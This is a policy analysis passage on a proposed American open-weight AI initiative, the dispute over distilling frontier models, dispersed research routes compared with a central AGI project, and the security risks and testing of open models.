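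OpenRouter doesn't represent the whole market well, though, because its customers are mostly developers who compare prices. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* cites an analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, which found that American models had 81 percent of app downloads in the third quarter of 2026. The 30-fold price gap is also a maximum, and the committees didn't estimate what a company would pay to run an open model itself.

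Their proposal is a "national American open-weight AI initiative" with four parts:

- public computing power for developers;
- shared facilities for testing models;
- "lawful access to American frontier models for training";
- "anchor demand from federal procurement", meaning that federal agencies would be dependable early customers.

The plan combines shared computers with purchase contracts, the two most limited forms of state involvement, and aims for affordable models rather than AGI. The government would not own the models or run the research.

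The third part, which is the most contentious, concerns distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. The committees accuse Chinese developers of secretly distilling American models through fraudulent accounts, and they now want American developers to have a legal way to do it. Uren expects OpenAI and Anthropic to fight this. They would have good reason to, since a company that had spent billions on a model would have to help a competitor build a cheaper one that anyone could download. The government could pay for access, which would raise its costs, or limit access to older models, which would weaken the result.

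Uren likes the proposal but finds the committees' evidence on risk vague. They warned that ordinary tests may miss problems in Chinese models, and he replies that this is true of any AI system. DoorDash told the committees that it treats its models' output as untrusted and checks it. Uren thinks the greater danger is that American developers lose the market. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* similarly argues that people calling for restrictions on Chinese models cite little evidence of a security threat, and that people everywhere will use the best models available.

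The initiative was one of 12 recommendations (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Others would bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Less than two weeks later the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). In *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), a press release from the House Select Committee on China, the committees said they had examined whether American strategy keeps organisations from having to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. A ban that took effect before a competitive American alternative existed would only deprive the organisations it covered of the Chinese option.

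### Dispersed routes and one central project

The table compares each route with a central AGI project on the scale of the cost estimates above.

| Route | Speed | Public cost | Resilience | Secrecy | Likely effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central AGI project | Slow to set up, then fast on one goal | About $11–100 billion a year | One bad decision affects everything | Strict | Alarm, spying, perhaps sabotage |
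| ARPA-style programme | Two to five years for each question | Tens of millions of dollars for a typical programme | Other teams continue if one fails | Open or classified | Little alarm |
| Focused research organisation | About five years | Tens of millions in total | One team, one goal | Usually open | Rivals can use the results |
| Prize | One to three years | The prize and the contest | Many teams | Low | Little alarm |
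| Shared public computing | Years to set up | Millions to hundreds of millions a year | Many users, one budget | Low | Little alarm |
| Public open-weight models | Probably months behind the frontier | Hundreds of millions or more | Copies survive anywhere | None after release | Competition for users, but rivals get the model |

A dispersed programme does best when a small team has a real chance of success. Suppose a single project with the whole budget has a 50 percent chance of solving a problem, and each of five teams with a fifth of the budget has a 20 percent chance. If the teams' outcomes are independent, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one succeeds. But if the problem needs a computer that costs half the budget, none of the five can buy it and they all fail.

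Dispersed work can also be secret. In the 1970s DARPA paid Lockheed and Northrop to compete on a design for an aircraft that radar could hardly detect, and Lockheed's classified prototype flew in 1977. An agency could organise secret AI research in the same way, but it would have to protect every team, and each team would need its own cleared staff.

A project's effect on rivals depends mostly on its purpose. China has little reason to fear a proof checker or a contest to repair software. An American open-weight initiative would compete directly with Chinese companies for customers, but that is much less threatening than a decisive strategic advantage. Beijing might still respond. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Those restrictions would make it harder for American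 companies to get Chinese models, which would partly serve the House committees' aims.

### Frontier training and dangerous capabilities

The main objection to dispersed programmes is that none could pay for a frontier model. DARPA's whole budget is about 4 percent of the $100 billion high-case AGI project. Splitting that $100 billion equally among 100 teams would give each $1 billion, less than half the cost of the 100-day run. These routes will not satisfy anyone who, like Aschenbrenner, thinks the state must control the most capable system.

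Supporters can reply that companies already fund frontier training, so public money does more where companies spend little. The AI Cyber Challenge worked this way, but such programs can leave a government dependent on companies. NAIRR and the Genesis Mission also rely on companies' machines and models, and a donor can withdraw or offer only what suits it. A government can reduce this risk by buying access under contract from several suppliers, which costs far less than training its own frontier model.

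China offers some evidence that a dispersed system can get close to the frontier. The News' *China’s open source dominance threatens US AI lead* reports the US-China commission's finding that the country's open ecosystem lets it innovate near the frontier "despite significant compute constraints". But if the House committees are right about distillation, Chinese developers got there partly by copying models that American companies had paid to train. A dispersed American programme would probably also need to copy such models.

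The other part of the objection is that open programmes could spread dangerous abilities. Developers can't recall a model after releasing it, and users can remove its safeguards, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out. Nvidia, which supports open-weight models and sells the chips that run them, concedes in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* that the models carry "real and distinct risks". The tools from the AI Cyber Challenge can help attackers as well as defenders.

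The House committees' own evidence strengthens this worry. They cite an American developer's report that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that was considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They write that anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. They also cite public reports that an attacker used a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several South Korean banks. An American open model good enough to replace Zhipu's would have many of the same abilities, and its safeguards would probably be as easy to remove.

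*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) calls for the United States to make safer open models a national priority. It cites a July estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities. An American open model that only matched those anyone can already download would add little danger and would be enough to win back customers, so the government could refuse to fund the release of any model that tests show to be more dangerous than existing open models. If China and the United States each kept trying to slightly outdo the other's latest release, however, this limit would keep rising.

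Someone would also have to run the tests. The administration's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). A public initiative could close that gap for the models it supports by requiring developers to pass the tests before releasing anything trained on government computers.
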